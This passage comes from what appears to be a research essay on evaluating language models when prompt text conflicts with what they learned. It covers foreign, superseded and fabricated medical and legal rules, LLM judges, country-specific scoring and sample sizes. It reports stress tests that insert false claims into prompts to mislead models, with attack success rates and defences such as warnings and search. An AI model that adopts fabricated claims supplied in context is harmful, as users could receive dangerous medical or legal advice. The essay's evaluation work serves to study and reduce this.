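These doubtful cases can't account for the whole result. Suppose the sample is representative, and models reasonably changed their answers in every case where the original answer might no longer hold. Attack success on the remaining questions would then be about 42%, since (51.5 − 15.7) ÷ 84.3 = 0.42. Excluding every sentence that wasn't clearly false lowers the figure to about 34%. Models do abandon correct answers because of false claims, though perhaps less often than the headline rate.

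The result for thresholds is less certain. The panel's sample included only five of the benchmark's 1,342 questions with a false threshold. It included none of the 2,197 questions from a Chinese-language dataset, because some reviewers didn't read Chinese. The released data also have no field for country or date, so a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar threshold can't tell whether it is fabricated or comes from another country. Zhou and colleagues list the multiple-choice format, the artificial text and the small size of the review as limitations, but they don't mention differences between national guidelines.

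The panel also judged how dangerous the models' answers were. In the 65 cases with a clearly false sentence, 29 answers (44.6%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. The same was true of 5 of the 21 answers (23.8%) where the sentence was less clearly false, and none of the three where it might have been true. At least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 47–70% for the same three models on the whole benchmark, so the sample seems to contain more failures than usual. The 44.6% figure therefore isn't the chance that a false claim leads to dangerous advice.

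### Warnings and search

Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the added text might be false, outdated or irrelevant, with an instruction to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with "accepted medical knowledge". On 600 questions, the warning lowered attack success by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points in three models, but the attacks still succeeded 28.5% to 57.4% of the time.

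The warning could do harm where the added text is a valid local rule. A model that mostly knows American medicine may take "accepted medical knowledge" to mean American guidelines, and following the warning would then mean ignoring NICE. Some evidence suggests that the warning doesn't make models ignore all added text. It also raised accuracy in a second version of the test, where the prompt contains a true sentence supporting the correct option and false ones supporting all the others. But those true sentences agreed with the answer key, so the result doesn't show how models given the warning would treat a valid local rule that conflicts with what they have learned.

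Web search cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1%, but on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only from 78.3% to 40.7%. The test used only the 93 hardest questions, and the models had initially answered few of them correctly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the percentages work out to 22 of 27 answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the questions weren't chosen because their answers differ by country. When answers do differ, search can return a genuine page from the wrong country.

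### When the model should follow the text

In the BMJ Best Practice experiment, Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven Gemini models cases of patients in named countries, along with either the BMJ edition for that region or the conflicting one. The matching edition raised the average score on International cases by 18.9 percentage points, to 77.0%. The conflicting edition sharply lowered scores on both US and International cases, to below the models' scores with no guideline.

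These models would probably score poorly on a robustness test because they readily follow documents that contradict their training. But the same readiness produced the 18.9-point gain. Bergamaschi and colleagues call this readiness necessary when a developer wants to steer a model towards local practice.

The prompt may have made the models more likely to follow the document than they would otherwise be, because it introduced the document as "the relevant clinical guideline" even when it was the wrong edition. If a model could tell that the patient was in England and the advice was American, it had to choose between that evidence and its instructions. The experiment shows that a wrong document can make answers much worse when the prompt presents it as the right one. A product that just lists search results might do better.

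Even with the matching edition, 23% of International cases fell below the top score, perhaps partly because the articles are long. On the ordinary US cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% when given the whole BMJ article on a disease and 96.2% when given only the section it needed. Whole articles cover many groups of patients, and the model sometimes followed advice meant for a different group. A model that fails to apply a local rule in its prompt may therefore have overlooked it among the other rules rather than rejected it.

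### Why models follow or resist a document

Earlier studies seemed to conflict on whether models follow documents or their own training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that those studies tested different situations. The experiment paired each of 450 factual questions, many about who directed a film or wrote a book, with a sentence giving a wrong answer. The table shows how often five models adopted the wrong answer.

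| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the sentence with the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| Answers first, then sees the sentence | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 70.8% |

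The instruction made the biggest difference. The last two rows, which come from a subset of 100 questions, use the same false sentence and differ only in the instruction. Rewording the prompt can therefore make the same model appear too ready or too reluctant to accept what a document says. The first row also overstates how often models abandoned a correct answer, since GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without any document.

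Models were also harder to mislead about well-known subjects. After answering first, Claude switched to the wrong answer 95.3% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.7% of the time on famous ones. If this holds for medical and legal rules, it would put smaller countries at a disadvantage. American rules are probably the best represented in training data, so a model may reject a valid local rule that contradicts a famous American one, yet accept almost any claim about a country its training data barely covers. Nobody has tested this directly, and a film's director is a simpler kind of fact than a treatment threshold.

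How believable a passage is also affects how well a model can set it aside. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed models a passage but told them to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of the questions as expected when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

The plausible passages weren't false, however. Sun and colleagues started from questions with at least two acceptable answers, identified the model's own answer, and showed it a passage supporting another. The 33.7% therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to ignore the passage, not how well it avoided error. Two national guidelines can create much the same situation, since both answers are defensible and each has a good source. If a test's fabricated rules are less plausible than its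 real ones, it will make misleading context look easier to detect than it is.

Asking the model to reason about the conflict helps with some errors but not with outdated information. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with altered documents. An instruction to override any text that conflicted with established facts raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy rose to 78.1% with a longer procedure, in which the model stated the document's answer and its own, found the claim on which they differed, and checked whether that claim violated "established history or science".

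Most of the gain came from documents with a swapped name or a logical contradiction. When the altered detail was a date or time, accuracy was 68.8% with no special instruction, 70.0% with the instruction and 71.3% with the longer procedure. These differences are within the margin of error. Superseded rules may be similarly hard to catch. Foreign rules should also be a problem for this procedure, because a threshold of 130/80 doesn't contradict history or science anywhere. The model has to determine whether the rule applies to this patient, not just whether it's true.

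*MisleadQA* (2026) tests this directly by having models judge, for 200 sampled items, whether a text applied to the situation in the question, regardless of whether the text was true. The models often failed to notice that a text did not apply.

### A crossed test

A benchmark can measure both skills by varying the kind of text in the prompt and whether the question names a country. The text can be locally valid, foreign, superseded or fabricated, which makes eight combinations in total.

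The 57-year-old man in the BMJ cases has a ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke of 8.4%. If his clinic readings were about 134/84, he should start blood pressure drugs under the current US guideline, but in England those readings wouldn't count as hypertension.

| Text in the prompt | Right response if he is in Ohio | Right response if no country is given |
|---|---|---|
| Locally valid: current US guideline, drugs from 7.5% risk | Start drugs | Say that US guidance supports drugs, and ask where he lives |
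| Foreign: current English guideline, hypertension from 140/90 | Start drugs, and explain that the text is English guidance | Say that English guidance wouldn't call this hypertension, and ask where he lives |
| Superseded: earlier US guideline, drugs from 10% risk | Start drugs, and explain that the threshold has changed | Say that this is an old US rule, give the current one as American, and ask where he lives |
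| Fabricated: an invented US rule, drugs from 12% risk | Start drugs, and say that the text doesn't match US guidance | Reject the 12% rule, give a real one with its country, and ask where he lives |

When no country is specified, "locally valid" and "foreign" both just mean a real, current rule from somewhere. The right response therefore has the same form in the first two rows of the last column. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends something similar for a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A good answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease and the date of notice, whereas a refusal withholds guidance that would be safe to give.

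The most informative comparison keeps the text the same and changes where the patient lives. If he lives in Leeds instead of Ohio, the English guideline applies and the American one is foreign. A model that gives the same answer for both places when given the English guideline is using it regardless of whether it applies.

Here are invented results for three models on 100 questions of each kind. Every question states the country, and none of the models can search. Each model gets 60 right when the prompt contains no extra text.

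| Model | No text | Locally valid | Foreign | Superseded | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the text | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never follows the text | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Follows it selectively | 60 | 95 | 57 | 48 | 57 |

A localisation test would include only the valid texts, so the model that always follows the supplied text would get a perfect score, even though it would give the wrong answer every time a search returned a foreign page. A robustness test would include only the fabricated texts, and the model that never follows the supplied text would have an attack success rate of zero. But that model also gets 40 questions wrong when given the correct rule, so a hospital couldn't correct it by supplying a protocol.

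An average over the four kinds of text would hide much of this. The three models would score 25%, 60% and about 64%, so the selective model would look barely better than one that ignores everything it reads. A model does well on three of the four kinds by ignoring the text, and the average gives those three too much weight.

Both extreme models also fail when the question names no country. One repeats the rule in the text and the other gives its default country's rule, both without specifying where the rule applies.

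### Running the test fairly

The prompt should introduce every text in the same neutral way, such as "A search returned this passage." Calling it "the relevant guideline" encourages the model to follow it, while adding "this may contain errors" encourages the model to distrust it. The source of the text also matters because it can indicate the country. A patient who uploads an NHS leaflet is probably in Britain, but a page that a search engine happened to find doesn't show where the patient is.

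The four kinds of text should also match in length, style and apparent authority. A builder can make the fabricated version by changing only the threshold in a real recommendation, after checking that the new number doesn't match a foreign or superseded rule. Short passages are better than whole guidelines, because a long document also tests whether the model can find the right paragraph.

The test also needs an irrelevant passage as a control. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models dropped the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases after reading an unrelated passage. If an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry, lowers accuracy as much as a foreign guideline does, the guideline's content isn't the cause.

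After each answer, the evaluator can ask in a separate prompt whether the text applied to the patient, as in *MisleadQA*. The reply helps show whether a model that followed the English guideline for a patient in Ohio missed the mismatch or detected it and followed the guideline anyway. A developer would need different remedies for these two failures.

LLM judges can make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Sun and colleagues found that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdict when that knowledge conflicts with the text it is given. For example, a judge that has learned the 130/80 threshold might mark the English answer wrong even when the answer key includes the English rule. Multiple-choice decisions can be scored without a judge. The judge then only has to check whether the model explained why the text did or didn't apply.

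### What can establish that a text is valid

To pass this test, a model needs information about who issued the rule, where it applies, when it was in force and where someone can check it. It can't rely on a passage's tone, because fabricated rules can sound as official as real ones.

As with an answer key, the issuer must have authority over the question being asked. The attribution also needs to be checked, because anyone can type "NICE recommends" in front of a false sentence, and the results for authority claims suggest that many models would accept it.

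A passage often omits the territory it applies to, because a guideline may state its scope only on the first page. A search tool that cuts documents into short passages can easily lose this information. A developer could label every retrieved passage with its country and issuing authority, much as Bergamaschi and colleagues did when they extracted regional differences. An evaluator could then test the model with and without these labels.

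A date helps only if the model can also find out whether a newer edition exists. This is hardest for rules that changed after the model's training. A model trained before August 2025 would have learned 10% as the American risk threshold for starting drugs, and might treat the genuine 7.5% as fabricated. If the model can search, it should check for a newer edition. Otherwise, it should report that the text's threshold differs from the one it learned and may come from a newer edition, and the grader should accept that answer.

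The best evidence is a source the model can open, preferably on the issuer's website. Finding the quoted sentence there rules out most fabricated rules, but not foreign or superseded ones. The rheumatic fever error in AusClinBench passed an automatic check because the old article still contained the old rule. The model also has to check that the page covers the patient's country and that nothing has replaced it.

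A model usually can't check a hospital's internal protocol against a public page, so it has to rely on how the text reached it. A hospital can put its protocols in the system prompt or in a database that only its staff can edit, and tell the model that text from there is genuine. The same words in a patient's message or on an unknown website would deserve less trust. A crossed test for hospitals should therefore present identical protocols through a trusted source and an untrusted one, and check that the model treats them differently. It should also include a genuine protocol with a dangerous typing error, such as a dose ten times too high, because a model that trusts the source should still question that dose.

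## Scoring and reporting results by country

A model's score depends partly on which country's standards the answer key follows. In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, all set in the UK. US and UK standards give different answers to 20 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 shared questions | 72 | 68 |
| US answers on the other 20 | 18 | 2 |
| UK answers on the other 20 | 1 | 16 |
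| Neither answer on the other 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Score with a US key | 90 | 70 |
| Score with a UK key | 73 | 84 |

Model A leads by 20 points when the answers are scored with the US answer key, but Model B leads by 11 with the UK key. The UK key is correct because the questions are about the UK. Someone who adapted an American exam by changing only the place names would still have the US key, and would wrongly rank Model A first.

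The US key also doesn't show how the models would do in the United States. Model B gave UK answers to UK questions, and might well have given US answers if the patients had been in Ohio. The evaluator would need paired cases to find out.

### When country-dependent questions are rare

Now suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions, and only 20 of them (2%) are country-dependent. The models answer those 20 as before and still get 90% and 85% of the shared questions right.

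| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a US key | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Score with a UK key | 88.3% | 84.9% |

Model A now scores highest with either answer key. Switching keys changes its score by only 1.7 points, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise, but the model still applies the US rule to 18 of the 20 country-dependent questions.

If *s* is the share of country-dependent questions, Model A scores 0.90(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s* with the UK key, and Model B scores 0.85(1 − *s*) + 0.80*s*. The scores are equal when *s* is 6.25%. Below that share, Model A scores higher even with the correct key.

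If 20% of a British clinic's questions are country-dependent, that ranking could mislead the clinic, because Model B would be better for it by 11 points. The clinic can calculate this if the evaluator publishes separate scores for the two groups of questions.

### What an average across countries hides

An average can also mislead when every question has the right answer key. *DLawBench*, the benchmark based on Chinese and US court cases, ranks 26 models overall and separately for each country. Each model acts as a lawyer, interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo. The prompt says which country's law applies. The main score, Resolution, averages how well the memo handles the facts and how many of the experts' listed legal points it covers.

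| Model | Chinese law | US law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.612 (1st) | 0.512 (1st) | 0.562 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.438 (10th) | 0.429 (5th) | 0.433 (7th) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.500 (5th) | 0.347 (12th) | 0.424 (8th) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.338 (21st) | 0.359 (11th) | 0.349 (15th) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.425 (12th) | 0.263 (18th) | 0.344 (16th) |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks one place above Kimi-K2.6 in *DLawBench*'s combined ranking, but Kimi is well ahead on Chinese law and Claude is well ahead on US law. A firm in Shanghai should probably choose Kimi, and a firm in Chicago should probably choose Claude. *DLawBench* gives the two countries equal weight, although it has more Chinese cases than US ones. Weighting every case equally would erase Claude's lead in the combined ranking.

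Someone who only wants the best model can rely on the average, because the same four models are the top four in both countries.

These results don't prove that Kimi is better at Chinese law than US law, because the cases differ in other ways. The Chinese cases are in Chinese and the US ones are in English. The US cases come from federal courts and contain more facts on average. They may also be harder, since 24 of the 26 models scored lower on them. Harder cases alone wouldn't explain why Kimi's rank drops from fifth to twelfth, but the change of language might.

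A country's score can also hide large differences between subjects. Within US law, GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and 0.231 on privacy, so its US average depends heavily on the mix of subjects.

### When an LLM judge overrides the answer key

A correct answer key helps only if the grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether LLM judges do. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer (the entry in the key) with a wrong one. For a question about what Iceland consists of, for example, they replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers". Each judge then graded both answers against both the original key and the altered one.

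| Answer key | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |

The judge only has to compare the answer with the key, so its own knowledge of Iceland shouldn't matter. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5, and the team kept only those that all 13 judges marked wrong. The table shows results for four of the judges on one dataset, NQ-Open, after the key had changed.

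| Judge | Accepts an answer matching a random replacement | Accepts an answer matching a plausible replacement | Wrongly accepts the original answer (plausible replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.9% | 99.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 3.0% |

When the original answer in the key was replaced with a plausible alternative, GPT-4o rejected 29% of the answers that matched the new key. Qwen2.5-72B often accepted the original answer when it no longer matched the key. Judges made almost no extra errors when the replacement matched their own answer. This suggests that the errors came from the judges' own knowledge rather than from misunderstanding the task.

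Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't go away as models get larger. But GPT-5 almost always followed the answer key, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary version. Current reasoning models are therefore probably much more reliable judges than GPT-4o, though evaluators who use cheaper models should still check those models.

Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Replacing the correct key with a plausible wrong one lowered its grading accuracy by 13.0 points under the standard prompt, 11.2 points when the prompt told it to rely only on the key, and 8.1 points when it had to reason first. But when the replacement key was random, reasoning first made the drop slightly larger.

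These failures could lead the judge to penalise correct answers from other countries, such as the English blood pressure threshold. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested false answers, not real foreign rules. The effect could be weaker for real rules, since the judge may also have learned the English threshold, and the question may indicate which country's rules apply.

In the invented example, a judge that erred as often as GPT-4o did with plausible replacements would accept only about 11 of Model B's 16 correct UK answers to the 20 country-dependent questions. A judge that erred as often as Qwen2.5-72B did would wrongly accept about five of Model A's 18 US answers. Either way, Model B's 11-point lead would shrink to six or seven points.

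### How strictly a judge should follow the key

Legal benchmarks differ widely in how far the judge may depart from the reference answer. Under the prompt for *PLawBench* (2026), the judge must assess only whether the reply contains the same content as the standard answer, not whether it is accurate. Fan and colleagues let their judge accept additions to the reference answer if the judge is "certain" that they are legally correct, so it relies partly on its own knowledge. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law, the reference answer is only a guide, and other defensible reasoning can earn full marks.

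There are good reasons to let replies differ somewhat from the official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used an LLM judge on questions about Korean statutes, and the judge's verdicts matched people's 88.3% of the time. Many of the judge's mistakes came from marking replies down for giving more detail than a short official answer.

A judge with too much freedom may accept an answer that doesn't match the key. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 verdicts. The judge had ignored the key and accepted an answer to another reading of the question, partly because the answer stated which reading it used. A judge might likewise credit a reply that openly applies American law to a question about Leeds.

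For country-dependent questions, the judge should be flexible about wording and reasoning but strict about which country's rule the answer applies. To help the judge, the answer key can list the other country's answer as an error, as the keys for the BMJ pairs do.

An evaluator with paired cases can also repeat Lee and colleagues' test using real rules. The judge grades the UK and US answers against the UK key, then against the US key. This would show directly whether the judge's knowledge of one country affects its verdicts about another.

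### Scoring the reasons as well as the answer

A judge that follows the answer key perfectly can still miss that a model used another country's rule. In the example, the US and UK answers are the same on the 80 shared questions, so Model A could have used American rules for all 72 it got right.

In *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kuzma argues that checking only the conclusion is inadequate for law. Kuzma wants legal AI systems to produce a structured record of the argument behind each conclusion. The table explains the main parts of such a record, using the case of the teenager who buys an online membership in Germany. The examples don't come from Kuzma.

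| Part of the record | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The laws or cases that support the conclusion | The German rules on contracts by minors |
| Authority ordering | Which source prevails if two conflict | The statute prevails over the website's terms |
| Defeaters | Facts or rules that overturn an otherwise sound conclusion | A parent approved the purchase afterwards |
| Burden of proof | Who has to prove a disputed fact | Whether the seller must prove that a parent agreed |
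| Procedure | The steps that are available and required | How to claim a refund, and by when |
| Temporal validity | Whether the rule was in force at the relevant time | The law on the date of purchase |

Kuzma describes answer-only scoring as a mathematical projection that keeps the conclusion and discards the rest of the record. Many records can lead to the same conclusion. For example, "The teenager can cancel" might rest on current German law, repealed German law or Californian law, and a grader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which.

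A record is valid only if its parts pass the checks that apply in its own jurisdiction. When the jurisdiction changes from California to Germany, the model therefore can't just reuse its conclusion. It has to build a new argument from German law or report that no valid argument exists.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* also describes truth in law as dependent on jurisdiction, date and the rank of the sources, and contrasts law with medicine in this respect. That contrast seems too sharp, since the right answer about a blood pressure of 135/85 also depends on the place, the body that issued the guideline and the guideline's edition.

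The main objection to structured records is the work they require. Kuzma's rubric has 14 criteria, so applying it to the 461 cases in *DLawBench* would take 6,454 judgments per model instead of 461. Experts would also have to write and check the correct entries. Even without Kuzma's full rubric, *DLawBench* needed 25 legal annotators. For CrossLex, Yang and colleagues also had their reviewers check that each cited law supported the conclusion.

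More criteria also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If a grader were right 95% of the time on each of 14 criteria, and its errors were independent, it would grade all 14 correctly for only 49% of records. Kuzma applies the framework to documented failures without measuring how often a full record would change a verdict, so it isn't clear that all 14 criteria are worth grading.

Other evaluations use simpler scoring methods. Vals AI (2025) compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, and citing relevant, valid law for 40%. With fixed weights like these, a wrong answer could still earn points for good citations. CrossLex's Grounded Joint score prevents this.

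Reporting separate scores avoids the need to choose weights for combining them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes separate measures for choosing the applicable law, citing the version in force at the time, and supporting claims with sources. In *LegalScope* (2026), an answer that cites no legal authority gets zero for citations but can still earn credit for its reasoning. *The AI Barrister Flight Simulator* includes a group of tasks about jurisdiction.

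For a benchmark that compares countries, a reasonable compromise is to score the answer, the country, the source and the date separately. The evaluator can do this for every country-dependent question and a random sample of the shared questions. The sample would show whether Model A was using American rules on the shared questions too. Procedure and burdens of proof need scoring only when the question depends on them. Scoring only the answer is good enough for a quick first comparison of many models.

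### How many questions are enough

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them with a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

In the invented example, under the UK key, Model B got 15 or 16 country-dependent questions right that Model A got wrong, and Model A got at most one right that Model B got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The overall result is less certain, because a split as uneven as the one across all 100 questions would occur by chance between 2% and 10% of the time, depending on which shared questions each model missed. The 20 country-dependent questions are therefore enough to show that Model B is better at UK rules, but the full test may not show that it is better overall.

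Most differences between models are smaller and need more questions. The approximate number is:

*n* = (1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²))² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in accuracy between the two models, and *D* is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose one model gets 80% of the UK's country-dependent questions right and another gets 70%. Only the better model is right on 20% of the questions, and only the other is right on 10%, so *d* is 0.1 and *D* is 0.3. The formula gives (1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539)² ÷ 0.01, or about 233 questions. A similar comparison for another country needs about as many again. A benchmark in which only 2% of questions were country-dependent would need nearly 12,000 questions to include 233 of them, so writing such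 questions deliberately is much more practical.

The evaluator would need even more questions if several cover the same topic. With nine questions per topic, as in the BMJ pairs, and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between results on the same topic, the number needed would be 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 times as large, or about 606.

The same paired test can compare one model's performance under two countries' standards. The evaluator counts the pairs where the model got only the US half right and those where it got only the UK half right. Publishing these counts with the number of pairs where it got both halves right would also show how often the model applied both rules correctly.

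### A reporting checklist

This table lists what an evaluator should publish, with entries for the invented 100-question test.

| What to report | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Country, authority and edition of the answer key | UK standards in force on 1 November 2026, with a source for each answer |
| Results for each country | UK: Model A 73%, Model B 84%. US: not tested |
| Country-dependent questions, shown separately | Model A 1 of 20, Model B 16 of 20 |
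| Shared questions | Model A 72 of 80, Model B 68 of 80 |
| Type of wrong rule on country-dependent questions | Model A: 18 foreign, 1 unclassified. Model B: 2 foreign, 2 unclassified |
| Paired test | Model B better on country-dependent questions; overall lead uncertain |
| Number of questions per country | 20 country-dependent UK questions: enough for a 75-point difference, too few for a 10-point one |
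| Grader | The program or LLM judge used, with its error rate for each country's answers |

Evaluators should group wrong answers by the type of rule applied, including foreign, superseded and fabricated rules, and count the answers that nobody could classify. In AusClinBench, most of the wrong answers were unclassified. Evaluators should report results separately for questions that name no country, because those questions need a different rubric.
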